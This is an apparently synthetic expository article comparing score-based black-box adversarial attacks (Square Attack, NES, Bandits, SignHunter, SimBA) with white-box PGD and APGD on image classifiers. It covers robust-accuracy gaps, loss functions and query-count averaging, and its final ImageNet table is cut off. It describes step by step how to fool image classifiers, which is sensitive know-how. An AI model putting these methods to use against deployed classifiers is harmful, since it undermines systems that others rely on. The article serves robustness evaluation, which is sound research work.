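# Score-based attacks compared with PGD on image classifiers: measured gaps in success rate and perturbation size

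## What is being compared, and what counts as a gap?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or the digit 7. The network computes a numerical score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the answer wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is called an attack.

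Projected gradient descent (PGD) requires full knowledge of the classifier. The attacker uses the network's weights to compute how the scores would respond to a change in each pixel, then changes the image accordingly. A score-based attack does not use the weights. The attacker submits images and uses only the returned scores to decide what to change next, which should be harder. Researchers measure how much harder by running both attacks on the same classifier and comparing the results, but the size of the difference depends a good deal on how they set up the comparison.

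### Scores, perturbations and ε

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the score-based attack that gives their paper its name. They write a classifier as a function f that takes a picture x, made of d values between 0 and 1, and returns K scores, one per class. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each rescaled from the usual range of 0 to 255. If y is the true class, the margin

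f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x)

is positive as long as the classifier is right. The attacker wants it below zero.

Given enough freedom, an attacker could simply replace the cat with a photograph of a truck, so the definition of an adversarial example has to include a limit. A picture x̂ is an adversarial example for x when three things hold:

- arg max_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y, meaning that the top-scoring class is wrong;
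- ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε, meaning that the change is no larger than ε;
- x̂ ∈ [0,1]^d, meaning that the result is still a valid image. A pure black pixel can only get brighter.

The points that satisfy the middle condition form the ℓp ball of radius ε around x. The subscript p specifies which norm measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed.

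An ε in one norm can't be compared directly with an ε in another. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a small colour picture by exactly 8/255, the perturbation's ℓ∞ size is 8/255, the usual limit for such pictures. Its ℓ2 size is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5.

Four datasets supply most of the test pictures, and each has customary limits.

| Dataset | Contents | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
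|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs, 100 classes | 8/255 | 0.5 | – |
| ImageNet | larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 3 | 40 |

The CIFAR limits for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and the ImageNet limit for ℓ∞ come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers. It took them from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same anywhere inside the ball. The MNIST value and the ImageNet ℓ2 value appear in the tests in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). The ℓ1 values come from *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), which also notes that ℓ0 has no established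 benchmark. Several CIFAR-10 defences on the leaderboard depart slightly from these conventions, using 0.031 (about 7.9/255).

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute the model's gradients. A score-based attacker has less information, and decision-based and transfer attackers have even less. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted class, without its score. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and hopes that they also fool the target.

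A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients and run a score-based attack, so the best possible white-box attack must do at least as well as the best possible score-based one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) tell researchers to check that their results come out in that order. But PGD is only one white-box attack and not necessarily the best, so a score-based attack can beat it. When that happens, Carlini and colleagues suspect gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust.

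Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class t that the attacker chose in advance, such as "truck". The targeted goal is harder to reach, so targeted and untargeted success rates are not comparable, even for the same classifier and the same ε.

Researchers also use targets to search for untargeted attacks. They aim at several wrong classes in turn and count any misclassification as a success. Croce and Hein did this with APGD, their version of PGD with an automatic step size. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, untargeted APGD with five random restarts left 46.03% of the test images correctly classified. APGD-T, which uses the same loss function but aims at nine target classes in turn, left 44.28%. Both figures measure untargeted success, even though the "T"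 stands for "targeted".

### Two ways to run the experiment

In the fixed-ε design the experimenter chooses a norm and an ε, gives each attack the same pictures, and counts how many it breaks. The usual result is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the attack, and a lower figure means a stronger attack. The gap in this design is

robust-accuracy gap = robust accuracy under the score-based attack − robust accuracy under the white-box attack,

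in percentage points. It is positive when the score-based attack is the weaker of the two.

In the minimum-norm design, the experimenter sets no limit on perturbation size and records, for each image x, the size d(x) of the smallest successful perturbation the attack found. Success rates are uninformative here, because any attack should eventually reach 100% if the perturbation can be arbitrarily large. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead. The gap is then most naturally the median distance under the score-based attack divided by the median under the white-box attack. A ratio of 2 means the median distance was twice as large under the score-based attack.

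That ratio can mislead if an attack runs out of queries (a query is one picture submitted and the scores returned) before it has fooled the classifier on every picture. The failures tend to be the hard pictures, so leaving them out makes the attack look better than it is. Either both averages must cover the same pictures, or the failures must count as very large distances, which won't distort a median as long as fewer than half the pictures fail.

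Scionis and colleagues tie the designs together with the robustness–perturbation curve:

ρ(ε) = the share of test pictures with d(x) > ε,

where a picture that the classifier gets wrong from the start has distance zero. Draw one curve for each attack on the same classifier. The fixed-ε design measures the vertical distance between the curves at a single ε, and the minimum-norm design measures, roughly, the horizontal distance between them.

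The picture also shows why a robust-accuracy gap means little without its ε. At ε = 0 neither attacker can change anything, so both curves start at the clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed images classified correctly. At a large enough ε both fall to zero. The gap opens and then closes between these two points, so an experimenter who picks ε near either one will find hardly any gap, regardless of how good each attack is.

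The robust-accuracy gap is least informative for standard classifiers, those trained without any defence. The RobustBench leaderboard lists one with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. Once robust accuracy under the white-box attack reaches zero, the gap equals the share of images that the score-based attack failed to break. It no longer reflects how much stronger the white-box attack is, while a ratio of distances still can.

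Most direct comparisons use a fixed ε, partly to save queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues left all but one of the minimum-norm score-based attacks out of their comparison because such attacks need significantly more queries.

### From robust accuracy to success rate

Papers on defences tend to report robust accuracy, and papers on score-based attacks tend to report success rate, the share of originally correct pictures that the attack makes the model misclassify. Converting between them takes one line. Take N test pictures, clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r. The classifier gets cN pictures right before the attack and rN after it, so the attack broke cN − rN out of cN:

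success rate = (cN − rN) / cN = 1 − r/c.

Images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack count against robust accuracy but are excluded from the success rate. The gap in success rate is therefore the gap in robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so it is larger unless clean accuracy is 100%.

The classifier that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* is a good example because attackers have tested it for years. It was adversarially trained on images generated with PGD. Croce and Hein attacked it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255. Their white-box attacks included APGD-CE, which is APGD with cross-entropy loss, run for 100 iterations. Their score-based attack was Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the margin, using up to 5,000 queries per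 image.

The clean accuracy is 87.14%, or 8,714 pictures. APGD-CE left 44.75% standing and Square Attack left 53.10%. The robust-accuracy gap is 53.10 − 44.75 = 8.35 points. The success rates are

- APGD-CE: 1 − 44.75/87.14 = 48.6%
- Square Attack: 1 − 53.10/87.14 = 39.1%

which differ by about 9.6 points. In pictures, APGD-CE broke 4,239 and Square Attack 3,404, or 80% as many. All of these numbers describe one experiment, and a reader who meets "8.35 points" in one paper and "9.6 points" in another should check the units before looking for a disagreement.

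The 8.35 points also depend on the choice of white-box attack. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a public contest for attackers, posted results for ordinary 20-step PGD at the same ε and later received a stronger entry that restarted PGD ten times. Croce and Hein also give the contest's 47.04% as the originally reported robust accuracy of this classifier. The following comparisons set the same Square Attack result of 53.10% against each white-box result.

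| White-box attack | Robust accuracy | Success rate | Gap to Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% | 46.0% | 6.06 points |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% | 48.1% | 7.89 points |
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 48.6% | 8.35 points |
| APGD-T | 44.28% | 49.2% | 8.82 points |

The score-based attack is the same in every row, but the gap grows by almost half from the top row to the bottom. A description of the gap to PGD is therefore incomplete without PGD's loss, number of steps and number of restarts.

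### Why the truth drops out

Both 44.75% and 53.10% are estimates of the classifier's true robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures it gets right under every perturbation in the ball. One successful perturbation proves that a picture does not belong in that share, but a failed attack does not prove that it does, since a better attack might have succeeded. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true figure, and Mądry and colleagues wrote that one can never be certain an attack has found the most adversarial example. Computing the true figure exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that for ℓp balls the problem is NP-hard even when the network has a single layer.

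Write r* for the unknown true robust accuracy, r_S for the score-based result and r_W for the white-box result. Then

r_S − r_W = (r_S − r*) − (r_W − r*).

The gap is the difference between the two attacks' errors in estimating r*, so r* cancels. A small gap may mean that both estimates are close to r* or that both are too high by about the same amount. Because r* cannot exceed r_W, the score-based estimate must be too high by at least the size of the gap. For the Mądry classifier, the gap is 8.35 points. AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that includes APGD-CE, APGD-T and Square Attack, lowers robust accuracy further, to 44.04%, so Square Attack alone overstates this classifier's robustness by at least 9.06 points.

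The minimum-norm design has the same limitation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the term *minimum adversarial distortion* for the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier on a given picture. Any distance an attack finds is at least that large. A score-based attack whose median distance is twice PGD's may therefore be more than a factor of two from the minimum, because PGD's distances may also exceed it.

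For some classifiers, researchers can compute a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation in the ball makes the classifier mislabel a given picture. The share of pictures with certificates is a lower bound on r*. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a verifiable CIFAR-10 classifier with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack, so r* lies between those two figures. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Certificates are usually much looser for networks trained without certification in mind, so attacks give a better estimate of r* for those networks.

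A strong attack's estimate of robust accuracy often seems to be only slightly too high. For the top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench, a later attack lowered AutoAttack's estimate from 42.67% to 42.66%. But for a defence on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that uses an unusual activation function, an evaluation with 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD-CE lowered AutoAttack's estimate from 18.50% to 7.40%.

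## How do PGD and the score-based attacks search?

PGD and the score-based attacks both search the allowed ball for the image that gives the classifier the highest loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. To choose the next image to try, a PGD attacker can compute a good direction, while a score-based attacker has to find one by querying the classifier. Most of the ingenuity in score-based attacks goes into using fewer queries.

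### The PGD step

The usual loss for PGD is cross-entropy. Write z_k for the score of class k. The network turns scores into probabilities,

p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j},

and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. It is near zero when the classifier is sure of the right answer.

The attacker starts at the original picture x, or at a random point in the ball around it, and repeats

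x^(k+1) = P_S( x^(k) + η s^(k) ).

Here S is the set of allowed pictures, η is the step size, s^(k) is the direction of the step, and P_S is the projection, which moves any picture outside S to the nearest one inside. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) defines s^(k) as the vector of length 1, in the norm that limits the attack, that has the largest inner product with the gradient of the loss. For ℓ2 that vector is the gradient divided by its length. For ℓ∞ it is the sign of the gradient, which is +1 for each pixel value whose increase raises the loss and −1 for each whose decrease raises it.

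The ℓ∞ projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255 for 20 steps. If a value starts at its original level and its gradient sign stays positive, it reaches 8/255 above the original after four steps, and clipping holds it there for the other sixteen.

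### Two ways PGD fails

Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

With a large fixed step, PGD crosses the ball quickly but then overshoots, while with a small one it settles well but may not get far enough. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum (each step keeps part of the previous one) on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, using seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss tended to flatten out early, below the level their own method reached. More iterations therefore don't necessarily make PGD stronger, and the number of iterations in a paper is a poor guide to the strength of its attack.

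The trouble with cross-entropy shows up in its gradient:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

When the classifier is almost certain of the right class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every term of the gradient is close to zero. ℓ∞ PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a tiny gradient does no harm unless limited numerical precision rounds it to exactly zero, which has no sign.

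Large scores are one source of gradient masking. If the scores of two classes differ by 5, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it lowers that probability to about 10^−217, far below the smallest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold. Croce and Hein tested this on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier by dividing its scores by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before running 100 iterations of PGD. With the original scores, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the scores was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

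### How APGD sets its step size

APGD starts with a step of 2ε. In ℓ∞ that is the full width of the ball, so the first step lands on a corner wherever the gradient is non-zero and the 0-to-1 limits don't interfere. Later steps add momentum:

z^(k+1) = P_S( x^(k) + η^(k) s^(k) )

x^(k+1) = P_S( x^(k) + α (z^(k+1) − x^(k)) + (1 − α)(x^(k) − x^(k−1)) ),

with α = 0.75. Three quarters of the weight is on the new step and one quarter on the previous move. (In these two lines z is a trial picture, not a score.)

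The attacker fixes the number of iterations N in advance, and that number determines a list of checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later gap is shorter than the one before by 3% of N, until the gaps reach a minimum of 6% of N. For N = 100 this puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink, so APGD explores the ball for a while with big steps and then has more frequent chances to take smaller ones.

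At each checkpoint APGD halves the step size if either of these is true:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects when the search is cycling. In a cycle, most steps may raise the loss without it ever exceeding its previous maximum. Whenever the step size halves, the search also restarts from the image with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps make the search more local and that image is the sensible place to focus it.

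Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes each) on 43 classifiers with ℓ∞ defences. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. On average, it left 54.00% robust accuracy, only slightly below the 54.84% left by the most successful single PGD version. Most of the models on which APGD did worse had gradient masking, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on those.

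### The DLR loss

Changing the loss made more difference. One alternative to cross-entropy is the CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which is the negative of the margin:

CW = −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i.

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. But it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disable it too. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the scale out ("logits" is another name for the scores):

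DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 ),

where z_π1 is the highest score and z_π3 the third highest. With scores of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves it at −0.5. For a correctly classified picture it always lies between −1 and 0.

The targeted form replaces the best wrong class with a chosen class t and changes the denominator:

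Targeted-DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 ).

Without that change, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever t was the third-highest class, so the loss would be −1 whatever the attacker did to the picture, and its gradient would be zero. APGD-T uses the modified loss and targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture.

Over the 43 classifiers, switching APGD from cross-entropy to the untargeted DLR loss lowered average robust accuracy by 5.47 points, from 54.00% to 48.53%. Replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD on cross-entropy lowered it by 0.84 points.

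### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attacker can still use the PGD update by putting an estimate in place of the gradient. The basic tool is the finite difference. For a direction v and a small number δ,

( L(x + δv) − L(x) ) / δ ≈ v · ∇L(x),

so two queries measure how steeply the loss L rises along v. Testing one pixel value at a time recovers the whole gradient, at a cost of d + 1 queries. That is 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 picture. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network with larger inputs, it is 268,204, and the attacker has to pay it again at every step.

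An attacker needs only a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues took a single ℓ∞ step of size 0.05 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest. Random signs are right half the time, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. The network misclassified more than 60% of the images.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) produces such an estimate from random directions. The attacker draws u_1, …, u_n from a Gaussian distribution, tests each direction forwards and backwards, and averages:

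ĝ = (1 / (σn)) Σ_{i=1}^{n} ( L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i) ) u_i.

The sum moves towards u_i if the loss rises along u_i and away from u_i if the loss falls, in proportion to the difference. The constant in front of the sum does not matter, because PGD uses only the sign or the direction of the result. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an older method, uses the same kind of paired difference but draws each entry of u_i as +1 or −1.

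Each pair takes two queries. Moon and colleagues tried population sizes of 50, 100 and 200 when tuning NES, all tiny next to the 268,203 input dimensions of Inception v3. For k random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is typically about √(k/d), or 0.014 for 50 directions on this model. The attack works by adding up many weak steps, which is why it uses so many queries.

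Ilyas and colleagues showed that NES gives nearly the same answer as least squares, and that least squares is the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Their way around this limit was to use what an attacker does know:

- The gradient changes slowly. Along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9.
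- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Averaging the gradient over square tiles leaves a vector that still points in roughly the right direction, and tiles of side k cut the number of unknowns by a factor of k².

The Bandits attack carries a running guess v of the gradient from step to step. It is named after bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the loss of the action just taken. In each round the attacker draws a random vector u and queries the images x + ε(v + δu) and x + ε(v − δu), where ε is here a small probe length. The attacker then shifts v towards whichever of v + δu and v − δu gave the higher loss, and moves the image along v in a PGD-like step. Two queries are too few to estimate a gradient from scratch, but they are enough to correct a guess that was nearly right one step earlier. Bandits uses the tiles by storing v at low resolution and enlarging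 it before each query.

Like PGD, all of these attacks depend on the slope of the loss near the current image. If a defence flattens that slope, the finite differences are zero or noise.

### Searching the corners of the ball

An ℓ∞ attack can avoid the gradient altogether by choosing only whether to change each pixel value by +ε or −ε. If the loss were linear in the pixels, its maximum over the ball would be at a corner, where every value has changed by exactly one of those amounts. Neural networks are not linear, but when Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most values of the final perturbations were at +ε or −ε. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners, so the attacks differ in which ones they try.

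Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious attack builds a set of pixel values to raise by ε and lowers all the others by ε. The attacker divides the image into blocks, 4 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and 32 pixels wide on ImageNet, which gives 8 × 8 blocks in each of three colour channels, or 192 in total. The attacker uses one query per block to measure how much the loss would rise if that block joined the set. It then measures the most promising block again and adds it if it still beats the runner-up's old measurement and raises the loss. After adding blocks, the attacker removes blocks by the same procedure, then splits every block into four smaller ones.

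The method saves queries by not measuring every block again after each addition. This is safe only if a block's gain can't grow as other blocks are added, and Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel counterexample in which adding a pixel gains 0.57 on its own and 1.43 after the other has been added. The method is therefore a heuristic, but apparently a good one, since a local search of this kind reached slightly higher losses than PGD on 100 CIFAR-10 samples.

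SignHunter, from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), starts with an arbitrary sign for each input value. It then flips signs in a fixed order, starting with all of them, then the first half, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single signs. It keeps a flip if the loss is at least as high as the best so far and undoes it otherwise. This works because the slope of the loss along a sign vector q is the sum of q_i g_i over all input values i, where g is the gradient. Each block contributes a separate part of the sum, so the attacker can decide whether to flip it without knowing the signs in the other blocks.

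In a lucky case, where all entries of the gradient have the same size and the initial signs are right for exactly the first half of the picture, the search recovers every sign in three queries. Flipping one value at a time on CIFAR-10 would take 3,073. A complete pass on a CIFAR-10 picture takes at most 8,191 flips. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete pass does at least as well as one ℓ∞ PGD step of size ε, provided that the finite differences approximate the slope well. In practice they set the probe size to ε, so each query in the first pass also tests a candidate adversarial image at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball.

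Later passes lose that property because the search restarts from the corner it has found and again adds or subtracts ε. A value already at +ε either stays there or returns to its original level, and if it returns, the image is no longer at a corner. On an MNIST classifier, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly saw the loss dip after each complete pass and conjectured that this was the reason.

### Square Attack, step by step

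The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues uses random search, a technique from the 1960s, and does not estimate the gradient. For an untargeted ℓ∞ attack, the steps are as follows.

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide to the picture. Each stripe shifts each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to this pattern.
2. Choose the side h of a square. It is the whole number nearest to √(p·w²), where w is the width of the picture and p is the share of pixels to change.
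3. Put the square at a random position. For each colour channel draw +2ε or −2ε, add it to every value of that channel in the square, and clip the result to the ball and to valid pixel values.
4. Submit the picture and compute the margin. Keep the change if the margin is lower than the best so far. Otherwise discard it.
5. Stop if the margin is negative or if the queries have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

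Step 3 uses 2ε because that is the distance between the two extremes, −ε and +ε. Adding 2ε moves a value at −ε to +ε, while a value already at +ε would move to +3ε and is clipped back to +ε. The attacker therefore replaces the perturbation in the square with one of eight colour shifts, and the perturbation stays at a corner of the ball except where a pixel is too close to black or white to shift by ε.

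With a budget of 10,000 queries, p halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, and the schedule is scaled proportionally for other budgets. On ImageNet p starts at 0.05, so for an image 224 pixels wide the square starts 50 pixels wide, shrinks to 35 after the first halving and ends at 3. Shrinking the square serves the same purpose as shrinking the step size in APGD, but the schedule is fixed in advance, regardless of the search's progress.

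Square Attack changes square patches because a convolutional network begins by sliding small filters over the image, and a filter responds most strongly if the change covers its whole window. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a square or near-square shape contains the most such windows. A 6 × 6 square contains sixteen 3 × 3 windows, while a 4 × 9 rectangle with the same area contains fourteen.

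Using a single sign per channel, like using tiles in Bandits, relies on neighbouring pixels having similar gradients. If the gradient is constant across an h×h square, h² equal changes all push the loss the same way. With independent random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total effect is smaller by a factor of about h. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues could prove convergence only for the version with independent signs, on smooth losses and without projection. Their proof does not cover the attack they recommend, because a one-sign square of even width has no component along a checkerboard pattern.

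They measured the effect of each choice on a standard ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.05, 1,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. Every variant in the table succeeded on every correctly classified image, so the query counts all cover the same images.

| Shape of the change | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | one per value | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
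| scattered pixels | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | one per value | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | random signs | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

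Most of the drop in average queries from 401 to 73 comes from combining a square shape with a common sign per channel. The common sign cuts average queries by only 15% when the changed pixels are scattered, but by more than half when they form a square, as expected if the benefit comes from neighbouring pixels having similar gradients. The striped start matters more for easy pictures, since it cuts the median from 26 to 11 but the average only from 91 to 73. On another ImageNet network, VGG-16-BN, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures.

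Ten runs with different random seeds gave an average of 72 ± 2 queries, so chance does not explain the larger differences in the table. The average stayed below 140 queries for starting values of p anywhere from 0.0125 to 0.4. But these results are for one convolutional network without any defence, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used other values of p on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The ℓ2 version needs a different kind of move. Under an ℓ2 limit, a bigger change in one place leaves less for everywhere else, so the attacker can't repaint a square freely. Instead the attacker picks two windows of the same size at random, erases the perturbation in one of them, and spends what that frees on the other. In each colour channel i the second window then has the length

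√( ‖ν_W1∪W2,i‖² + ε²_unused / c ),

where ν is the current perturbation, W1 and W2 are the two windows, c is the number of channels and ε²_unused is the part of ε² that clipping has left unspent. If the two windows do not overlap, hold lengths of 0.3 and 0.4, and nothing is unspent, one ends up at zero and the other at 0.5. The total stays exactly at ε before the final clipping.

The new pattern combines the perturbation already in the window with a bump that has two peaks of opposite sign, which resembles the small, high-contrast spots that successful ℓ2 perturbations tend to have. The search starts from a 5 × 5 grid of these bumps instead of stripes. On the same ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 5, this version averaged 616 queries and failed on 0.7% of images, while a version with independent signs averaged 1,050 queries and failed on 3.3%. The choice of starting pattern made little difference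 here.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with cross-entropy on the target class. With a margin, the target's highest-scoring rival keeps changing between iterations, and they suspect that updates that lower one rival's score then undo earlier updates that lowered another's.

### What one step costs

A forward pass runs the network from a picture to its scores. A backward pass, which only a white-box attacker can run, works from the loss back to the picture and gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value at once. It takes computation comparable to a forward pass, regardless of the number of pixels.

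| Attack | Cost of one step |
|---|---|
| PGD, APGD | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Finite differences, one value at a time | d + 1 forward passes (3,073 on CIFAR-10) |
| NES or SPSA with n pairs | 2n forward passes |
| Bandits | 2 forward passes |
| Parsimonious | 1 forward pass per block measured |
| SignHunter | 1 forward pass per flip |
| Square Attack | 1 forward pass |

A Square Attack step takes the least computation but also gives the attacker the least information. On a CIFAR-10 image, a PGD step yields 3,072 derivatives, while a Square Attack step yields one number, the new margin, which the attacker uses only to accept or reject the change.

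Even if a backward pass takes twice as much computing as a forward pass, the 100 iterations that Croce and Hein gave APGD-CE are equivalent to about 300 forward passes. On an image that resists both attacks, Square Attack's 5,000 queries therefore take nearly 17 times as much computing. In one of their MNIST comparisons, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly matched the counts by giving SignHunter 5,000 queries and PGD 50 restarts of 100 steps, but PGD also got 5,000 backward passes. Moon and colleagues list 20-step PGD as using 20 queries, which counts its forward passes but not its 20 backward passes, which a score-based attacker cannot run.

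## How are query counts averaged, and what do the averages hide?

A score-based attack needs thousands of queries for some images and only one for others. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that work without the model's weights, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran Square Attack against Inception v3 on ImageNet. The attack's random starting pattern, which uses a single query, fooled the network on about 35% of the images.

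Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) found a similar spread with SimBA in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. SimBA is a score-based attack that picks a random direction from a fixed set, adds a small step in that direction, and tries subtracting the step if adding it did not help. For SimBA-DCT, a version that uses only smooth, wave-like directions, the median on ResNet-50 was 582 queries and the average was 1,283, because a few images needed far more queries than the rest.

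Researchers have to reduce this spread to one or two numbers. They also have to decide what to do with the images that the attack never broke, which have no query count at all. There are four common summaries:

- The success-only average is the mean number of queries over the images the attack broke.
- The success-only median is the number of queries within which the attack broke half of those images.
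- The capped average is the mean over all attacked images, with each failure counted as the full budget.
- The joint-success average is the mean over the images that every compared attack broke.

Suppose attacks A and B are run on the same 100 images, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. A succeeds on 90 images with 100 queries each and fails on the other ten. B succeeds on the same 90 with 100 queries each, and on the other ten with 9,000 each. B does at least as well as A on every image.

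| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 100% |
| Success-only average | 100 | 990 |
| Success-only median | 100 | 100 |
| Capped average | 1,090 | 990 |
| Joint-success average | 100 | 100 |

B looks ten times worse on the success-only average. The attacks tie on the median and the joint-success average because neither measure reflects the ten hard images. B comes out ahead only on the capped average, and narrowly, because 9,000 queries is close to the number counted for a failure.

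Papers commonly report query counts for successful attacks only. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the mean and median over successful attacks, along with the failure rate, and Guo and colleagues give the average number of queries until success. Moon and colleagues give the mean and median and add an average over a common set of images. In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 29 query-based attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) list an average, a median and a success rate for each attack. When they test whether their results hold for other samples of images, they define the average as the total number of queries over all 1,000 images divided by 1,000, with each image contributing at most the maximum number of queries. If a failed image contributes that maximum, this is a capped average.

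### The curve behind the averages

All of these except the joint-success average follow from one curve,

s(q) = the share of attacked images that the attack breaks within q queries.

With a budget of B queries,

capped average = Σ_{q=0}^{B−1} (1 − s(q))

success-only average = Σ_{q=0}^{B−1} (s(B) − s(q)) / s(B).

The capped average is the area between the curve and 100%. The success-only average is the area between the curve and its final height, divided by that height. This division removes the success rate from the result, so an attack that breaks 40% of the images has the same success-only average and median as one that breaks 80% if its curve is half as high at every q.

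A reader who has only a published table can still recover the capped average. If s is the success rate, A the success-only average and B the budget,

capped average = s·A + (1 − s)·B.

The success-only median also gives one point on the curve of success rate against query count. An attack with success rate s and median m broke a fraction s/2 of the images within m queries.

### Three attacks on ImageNet

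Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with Bandits and SimBA-DCT on three ImageNet networks trained without a defence. They used untargeted ℓ2 attacks with ε = 5 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The capped averages below are computed from their failure rates and success-only averages.

| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Success-only average | Success-only median | Capped average |
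|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 660 | 2,320 |
| Inception v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 564 | 3,970 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 | 1,730 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 392 | 1,560 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 467 | 1,780 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 170 | 680 |
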